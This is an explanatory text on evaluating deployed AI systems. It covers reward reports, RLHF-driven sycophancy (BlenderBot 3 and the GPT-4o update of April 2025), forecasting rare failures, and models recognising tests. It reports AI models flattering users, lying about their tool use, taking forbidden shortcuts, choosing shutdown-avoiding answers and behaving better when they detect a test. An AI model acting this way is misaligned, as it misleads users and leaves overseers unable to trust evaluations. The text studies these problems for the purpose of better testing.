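Gilbert and colleagues addressed their original proposal to policymakers as well as designers, so they evidently did not expect to rely on goodwill alone. A regulator could require reward reports, but the answers might not be useful. Companies in China must file explanations of their algorithms with the government, according to Mehta and colleagues. Two scholars examined the public part of a filing on Weibo's list of popular searches and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what the filing said. Canada's assessment relies heavily on yes-or-no questions, which leave little room to describe the design choices that might cause harm.

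The people who write a report also have an interest in how it reads. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviews studies of how organisations document their AI systems, in which some developers copied text from documents about other systems, left questions unanswered when they would have had to look up the answers, or recorded mainly what was useful to themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds AI documentation inconsistent in content and quality. To address this, the reward report template has writers state who can contest the system's decisions, and suggests letting a defined group demand an audit. In the traffic example, the two cities can contest the controller's performance at every meeting. This provides a check on Caltrans only for the people those cities represent, and it depends on Caltrans sharing accurate data.

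Gilbert himself later joined in the criticism, writing with Mehta and Rogers that reward reports do not track performance on key metrics over time, because a person has to update the text. They propose linking the report to a continuous flow of user feedback, sorted under standard headings. For language models they suggest the seven measures of HELM, a collection of tests covering accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. This would make versions easier to compare and the reports less dependent on what designers choose to mention. But standard headings suit problems that people already know about, and a complaint about lorries in a quiet street would not fit under any of HELM's seven.

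The hardest objection to answer is the amount of work that repeated evaluation takes. The sample traffic report covers a single motorway exit, yet it assumes that three agencies meet eight or nine times a year, with fresh data and a new entry each time. Even this invented report is inconsistent, dating the discovery of the diesel effect to version 0.4 in its changelog but to version 0.3 in its entry on failure modes. Public comments can add much more work. US federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects since 1970, and Mehta and colleagues cite one from 2020 that drew about 59,000 comments. They also warn that such statements often justified projects instead of holding anyone to account for their effects.

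Gilbert and colleagues reply that the report helps the designers themselves understand how a complicated system came to behave as it does. The traffic officials' search through the changelog is an example. This argument seems fair for systems that affect many people and change often, where engineers would otherwise have to reconstruct old decisions from memory. For a small recommender with a stable design, a dated list of changes and two or three numerical triggers would probably provide most of the benefit with much less work.

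## Chatbots trained on user feedback

Many chatbots are trained partly on what users and paid testers think of their replies, so people's approval is part of the reward. If developers also judge the finished chatbot by approval, they are evaluating the policy with the same signal that trained it.

### Approval as a reward

A chatbot is a policy whose state is the conversation so far and whose action is the next reply. No program can calculate how good a piece of advice is, so developers ask people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores replies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the standard training objective, which assumes that

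$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the replies, and $r$ is the reward. Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With the usual penalty for moving away, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

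where π₀ is the chatbot before this training and β is the strength of the penalty.

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to please or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how this kind of training can increase sycophancy. Even a mild preference for agreement among raters can make a chatbot agree much more often. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original chatbot agrees 10 per cent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60 per cent of comparisons, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then raises the share of agreeing replies from 10 to 46 per cent with β = 0.2, and to 86 per cent with β = 0.1.

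Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons provide a similar signal, except that each user usually sees only one reply. These ratings are a reasonable measure of quality if the chatbot wasn't trained on user approval. If it was, its ratings should rise whether or not its replies have improved.

### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. It could search the internet and remember facts from earlier in a conversation. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta planned to retrain the chatbot on batches of these conversations and reactions. Today's chatbots are far more capable, but few companies have published as much as Meta did about how users' feedback compares with other people's judgments.

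Before BlenderBot 3's release, crowdworkers talked to it and to earlier chatbots, and assessed every message they received. Shuster, Xu and colleagues collected 100 conversations, or about 800 assessed messages, for each chatbot (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

| | BlenderBot 1 | BlenderBot 2 | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable messages | 14.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Factually incorrect messages | 5.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
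| Engaging messages | 93.9% | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| Average final rating | 4.32 | 4.11 | 4.45 |

The figures in the first row are shares of messages, although the sample reward report by Gilbert and colleagues describes them as shares of crowdworkers. They are good evidence that the new chatbot used more knowledge in short conversations, but they don't show that people liked it more. The oldest chatbot had the most engaging messages, and its final rating was not significantly lower than the new one's. A team that measured only engagement would have had no reason to release the new version.

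Each test conversation had 15 messages, seven from the crowdworker and eight from the chatbot, and the crowdworker played an assigned role. Public conversations averaged about 23 messages (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). The tests therefore reveal little about faults that develop slowly, such as contradicting something said twenty messages earlier. The tests also lacked hostile users. In about a quarter of public conversations, a safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages. Crowdworkers judged 2.4 per cent of the chatbot's messages in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.6 per cent in the others.

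Public feedback comes from real users but covers only a few of the chatbot's messages. In an early sample of 9,197 messages from the largest version of BlenderBot 3, users liked 4.0 per cent and disliked about 3 per cent. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people react only to exceptional messages, so the chatbot might be much worse than the feedback indicated. Later data support this suspicion. Crowdworkers judged about 17 per cent of the chatbot's public messages to be bad, while users gave a thumbs-down to about 2 per cent. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that only about 6 per cent of the bad messages received a thumbs-down.

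To find out whether the reactions were reliable, Shuster and colleagues showed a sample of messages to crowdworkers. They agreed with 70 per cent of users' likes and 79 per cent of their dislikes. But the team counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which makes agreement with dislikes easier and agreement with likes harder. Xu and colleagues later used a majority vote, and asked whether messages were good or bad:

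| Users' reaction | Messages that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 90% |
| None | 83% |
| Thumbs-down, all reasons combined | 49% |

A thumbs-up adds little information, because most messages were good. A thumbs-down is much more informative, though crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that received one. The crowdworkers may have been wrong about some of these, since only the user knew what they wanted. Users and crowdworkers can also agree and both be wrong, because both may like a confident but false answer.

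The paper's figure of 42 per cent for rude or inappropriate messages describes the users' own bad messages, as judged by crowdworkers. The reward report seems to misread this figure when it suggests that crowdworkers were more reluctant than users to call the chatbot rude, perhaps because of cultural differences. A better objection in the report is that the menu for explaining a thumbs-down had no suitable option for a reply that was accurate and relevant but off-putting, such as excessive flattery, which would have ended up under "other".

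Meta retrained the chatbot as BlenderBot 3x, using a reward model that Xu and colleagues built from crowdworkers' labels and users' reactions. Evaluators judged 94.4 per cent of its responses to be good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. The new version improved by the team's chosen standard, but it had also been trained to give responses that people would call good. The risk of flattery was probably smaller than in training on users' reactions alone, because crowdworkers have less reason than users to reward praise of the user.

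The team was more concerned about "trolls", users who deliberately reward bad behaviour. In an experiment where half the users were trolls, the best filter reduced the trained model's error rate from 31 to 12 per cent. But a filter designed to detect hostile users would not remove a sincere thumbs-up given to a flattering reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update passed these tests.

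The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In an early assessment, the company says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says each change had looked beneficial individually.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original chatbot flatters in 10 per cent of replies, β is 0.2, and the old reward is 0.36 lower for a flattering reply than for a plain one. Training on the old reward reduces flattery to 1.8 per cent of replies. Now suppose three changes each raise the reward for flattery by 0.16. Any one alone leads to flattery in 3.9 per cent of replies, which a tester could easily overlook. All three together make the reward higher for a flattering reply than for a plain one, and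 flattery rises to 17 per cent.

OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Separate safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

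The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new model.

Expert testers at OpenAI also talk to each candidate model, an exercise known informally as a "vibe check", and some said that this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model.

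The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new model praised poor ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the next two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

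This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check the test results behind it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Their reporting supports the main sequence of events but differs on two points. First, three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the candidate's sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Second, the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

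### How both tests could pass

The offline tests missed the flattery because they did not measure it. A model can solve more mathematics problems and still tell a user that a bad business plan is brilliant. The A/B test used real people, but it measured whether they liked the replies, which is close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. People who enjoy flattery would therefore give it a thumbs-up in both training and the test.

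The test may even have selected for flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on users, and that the winner stood out because people preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. Suppose several candidates give equally good advice, and users give a thumbs-up to 5 per cent of plain replies and 6 per cent of flattering ones. A candidate that flatters in a tenth of its replies gets a thumbs-up 5.1 per cent of the time, and one that flatters in half of them wins with 5.5 per cent. A larger A/B test would only make that result more certain, because the error comes from the metric rather than from sampling.

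The company could have measured flattery directly with a fairly small test. It could have drawn 500 replies from each group and asked people outside those conversations, who were not themselves being flattered, to mark the flattering ones. If the share of flattering replies had risen from 5 to 15 per cent, the difference would have been more than five standard errors. The judges would have needed clear instructions and might have missed subtle cases.

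Only the expert testers provided evidence that did not depend on a predetermined metric. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls trusting the metrics over the testers the biggest miss. That seems right in this case, but it is harder to apply as a general rule, because experts who talk to every candidate model will often find something slightly odd, and some of their doubts will be about harmless changes of style. A company could require that someone investigate a doubt before launch, for example by collecting 50 replies that illustrate it and scoring them against the old model's replies to the same requests.

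### Whether the quick rollback was a success

OpenAI argues that its evaluations cannot catch everything, and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone. On this view, the process worked reasonably well. The company recognised the fault within about two days of completing the rollout and withdrew the model soon afterwards, which was fast given that many harms of a deployed policy take months to discover. It could first reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, and it still had a working earlier version to return to. Its detailed public explanation was also useful, and Willison compares it to a good report on a service outage.

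The speed is less reassuring because the fault was so obvious. Users immediately complained in public about absurd praise, including praise for a mock proposal to open a "soggy cereal cafe". A model that agreed slightly too often with people's suspicions about their families would probably not have caused the same reaction. The sample reward report on BlenderBot 3 had suggested that a major public controversy might trigger a new evaluation, but such a trigger works only for failures that people recognise and want to share.

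The problem began before 24 April. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that withdrawing one version after a few days did not end the problem, particularly as the restored version had some of the same faults. We cannot tell from them how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or whether the April update caused any of them.

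The rollout also reached everyone within two days. Keeping the model at 1 per cent of users for another week would have exposed about five million people, enough for detailed checks, while sparing most users. But this would have helped only if OpenAI had looked for something other than approval. The earlier A/B test had also limited exposure, and OpenAI took its favourable result as a reason to launch. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI could reverse a release quickly, but only weak evidence that it would notice a less obvious fault.

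### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users tire of, but might not with flattery they continue to enjoy. A person who becomes dependent on a chatbot may also report being satisfied for a long time.

In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to expert testers, announce even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, but they may differ from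 people who turn to a chatbot in distress.

Later documents show that OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published with its next default model in August 2025, lists less sycophancy among the improvements. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the card's results on a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real use and invite a bad reply. The last GPT-4o model scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The card's results also include early A/B tests, in which the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones.

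This is a clear improvement in method, because both an offline and an online test measured the behaviour that the April tests had missed. The numbers still come from the company that trained the model, and a relative fall does not show how common the behaviour remains. A fall of 69 per cent could be from 10 per cent of replies to 3.1 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.31 per cent. *GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the reduction a large improvement but warns that training against obvious sycophancy may produce a subtler kind that users do not notice.

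In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Language models graded the replies in these evaluations, which makes large tests practical, but a grader may judge kindness and helpfulness by the same standards that shaped the tested model's replies.

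*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that people who had become attached to GPT-4o complained about GPT-5, and that Altman then restored the old model for paying users. In October he announced a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company can include a good sycophancy test in its release process and still be under pressure to improve the metric whose effects the test was meant to correct.

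### Independent tests

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report two outside assessments of GPT-5. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it had improved significantly in simulated mental health crises but still had difficulty when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both assessments support OpenAI's claim of progress, although they measure responses to distress and not sycophancy in general.

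Evaluators can test for sycophancy directly by asking a model the same factual questions with and without a false belief stated by the user. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly when the user expresses no opinion, and 65 when the user first suggests a wrong answer. The 10 original mistakes are failures of knowledge, and the additional 25 suggest sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* separates the two in the same way, by counting only agreement with a false view that the user has implied. *PARROT* (2025) tests how well models keep giving correct answers under persuasion.

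These tests need a correct answer, so they do not cover much of what went wrong in April 2025. For example, there is no answer key for how much to encourage someone who wants to leave a job. Researchers can instead compare the chatbot's advice with advice from experienced people, or describe the same quarrel once from each side and check whether the chatbot agrees with both. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits several dimensions of sycophancy across generations of Google's Gemini models. Separate measurements are more informative than a single score if a new version flatters less but gives in more easily.

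Testing only single replies can also make a model look less sycophantic than it is. If a model accepts a false claim 5 per cent of the time, and each repetition has the same independent effect, it will accept the claim at least once in about 40 per cent of conversations with ten attempts. The real rate may be higher or lower, because a model that has rejected the claim twice may become more consistent, or may treat the user's persistence as evidence. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy under sustained pressure, and *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) examines how the task, the model and the type of pressure affect it.

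A chatbot can also get a low sycophancy score for a bad reason. One that never changes its answer passes every test of resistance to false claims, but it also rejects valid corrections. Suppose one model changes its answer after 10 of 100 false objections and 80 of 100 valid ones, while another changes its answer after none of the false objections and 10 of the valid ones. The second model has the better sycophancy score but is probably worse to work with. Test sets therefore need both false and valid objections. Like other test sets, they also need to be renewed. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

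Most of these tests examine what the chatbot writes, but *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studies how it affects the people who read it. Novices worked on problems with chatbots, and the researchers encouraged them to state their beliefs in their messages, which gave the chatbots something to agree with. The study concludes that sycophantic models mislead novices. Experiments like this are slower and more expensive than scoring replies, but they measure the harm more directly, and their results don't depend on whether participants enjoyed the conversation.

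A study published in Nature in April 2026 found that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026), which cites the study, proposes a continuous measure of how far a model defers to its user. ChatGPT's users can now choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", so a good result for the default setting does not show how the others behave.

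## Forecasting how language-model agents behave after release

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to run programs, edit files, search the web and send requests to other systems, sometimes for hours on a single task. Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to complete long tasks. The state is everything the agent has read and done so far, and an action is a message or a call to a tool.

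People use a popular model far more often than its developer can test it. A model that completes 10,000 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would produce 30,000 failures over 100 million uses.

Agents' tasks also last longer than most tests. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step, it will do so in 0.2 per cent of 20-step tests but in almost 10 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. The chance per step may also rise as a task goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern in November 2026, arguing that single-prompt tests may not show how a model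 behaves as a conversation develops.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A language model's replies vary by chance, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that each got a harmless reply when tried once may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in fifty.

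Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts can measure $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$, but not $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Since a share $1/n$ of prompts has a score above $\psi(n)$,

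$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi(n)+b\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n)=\exp\left(-e^{\,b/a}\,n^{1/a}\right)$$

where $a$ is negative. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q(n)$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the formula holds, it will keep falling by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold.

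| Prompts | Highest probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 100 million | 30% | Forecast |

A tester who collected one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure. Small probabilities of failure also add up over many prompts.

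Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base versions of both. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when 900 prompts were used to predict 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe to release. The simpler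 method underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

The new method had a larger advantage in predicting what share of prompts would have a probability above some threshold. On average, its predictions were off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of thousands.

A second experiment was closer to how agents behave. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power or keep it from being shut down. When forecasting the highest probability of that answer, the method had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no test prompt had made the unwanted answer more likely than the alternative, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so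 the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an answer is quite different from taking an action in the middle of a long task.

The forecast depends on only ten numbers. If the highest probability in the example had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100 million prompts would fall from 30 to 1 per cent. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million also means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, while the experiments extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. That assumption fails when people rephrase a request until it works or find a new use for the model.

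Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose one specific harmful text and calculated its probability directly from the model's output. If the behaviour can take many forms, they have to collect many replies to each prompt. They did this in a smaller experiment, with 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and correctly forecast 75 per cent of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. A hundred runs per prompt would rarely be practical for an agent that works for hours on each task.

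### Replaying old conversations

Developers can also put the new model in situations that the old one has encountered. OpenAI published a version of this idea in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues develop it further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the two sets of rates.

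In replay, the new model chooses its own action in each state, so there is no need for the importance weights used in off-policy evaluation. But like a shadow run, replay covers only states that the old model reached, and it stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 comparisons, it reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, and a median error of a factor of 1.5.

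The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change between models would probably get a high correlation too. The results for GPT-5.4 allow a direct comparison with that assumption. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
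|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it missed the rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance. It beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better than that assumption's. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues emphasise these larger changes, which matter most for a release decision, but a developer does not know before release which categories will change that much.

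Replay predicted the direction of changes more often than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content over three releases, replay predicted the direction of 12 and the difficult prompts predicted 7. This is not surprising, since OpenAI warns in GPT-5.4's system card that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average use.

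The team registered only the first of its two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, in March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the second set in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The first set did not do significantly better than either baseline.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team has since fixed the difference it suspects was the main cause, so later forecasts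 may be better.

The audit for new misbehaviour had one success: run on replayed conversations, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. The evidence is limited to this one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the check after the release. The same kind of grading model also produced the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If it misses a subtle lie before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will still match the "actual" rate.

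OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 100 million messages would contain 500 cases. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, as other researchers have done for rare failures in simulators.

Outsiders cannot replay private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT data. They correctly identified which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. An outside auditor could use WildChat to look for large problems, but not to check a company's figures closely.

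### Replaying work with tools

An agent's tool responses depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites, that may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore use a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator can consult the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of some network services.

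They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to an agent. A judging model was given the real ending of a task and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time with it, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use.

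This is encouraging, but reproducing an old model's behaviour is easier than predicting a new one's. If the new agent tries a different solution, the record of the original task is less useful, and the simulator has to generate more without it. The team used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have several ways to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and the results differ widely. Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2. They showed the model a record of its own work and asked whether the record came from a test. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how people or programs oversee it.

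| Source of the task | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The first measure shows what the model can recognise when asked, and the other two show what it writes without being asked. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conventional test as a test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations looked much like real ones on all three measures, which is perhaps the strongest argument for replay.

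Models seem to be recognising evaluations more often but mentioning it less. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned this awareness in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. The drop could mean that the newer model recognises tests without mentioning it, or that whether it is being tested seldom affects its work unless someone asks. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research also found test recognition in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

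Researchers disagree about how models' recognition that they are being tested affects the results, and many fear that it makes models look safer than they are. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, special training reduced covert rule-breaking in models such as o3 and o4-mini from about 13 to 0.4 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers also showed that recognising a test caused models to break fewer rules, so the training may have partly taught them how to behave in tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) likewise say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

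A small experiment from November 2026 suggests the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when told in one added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The post calls its findings very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

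Even imperfect recognition of tests could badly distort their results. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 7 per cent of tasks when it suspects it is being tested and in 34 per cent when it doesn't. If it has this suspicion in 80 per cent of tests but only 5 per cent of real tasks, it will take shortcuts in about 12 per cent of tests and 33 per cent of real tasks. The assumed rates come from different models, so the example shows only how large the effect could be.

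A study OpenAI published the same month found the opposite. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real tasks from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 23 per cent of real tasks. Yet all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

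This may be because the models often misjudged what the test was about. They succeeded in 61 per cent of runs where they correctly inferred that they should heed warnings, compared with 23 per cent of runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. This comparison does not prove that misjudging the test caused the failures, since some scenarios may have been clearer than others. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they matched tests with real tasks only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

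The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model that recognises a test may do whatever it thinks the test rewards, which can be safer or less safe than its usual behaviour. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. More realistic tests would help, but a model can recognise even a replay of real conversations as a test if the simulated tools contradict each other. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that an environment which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so evaluators have to check a test's realism again for every new model.

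### Internal use before release

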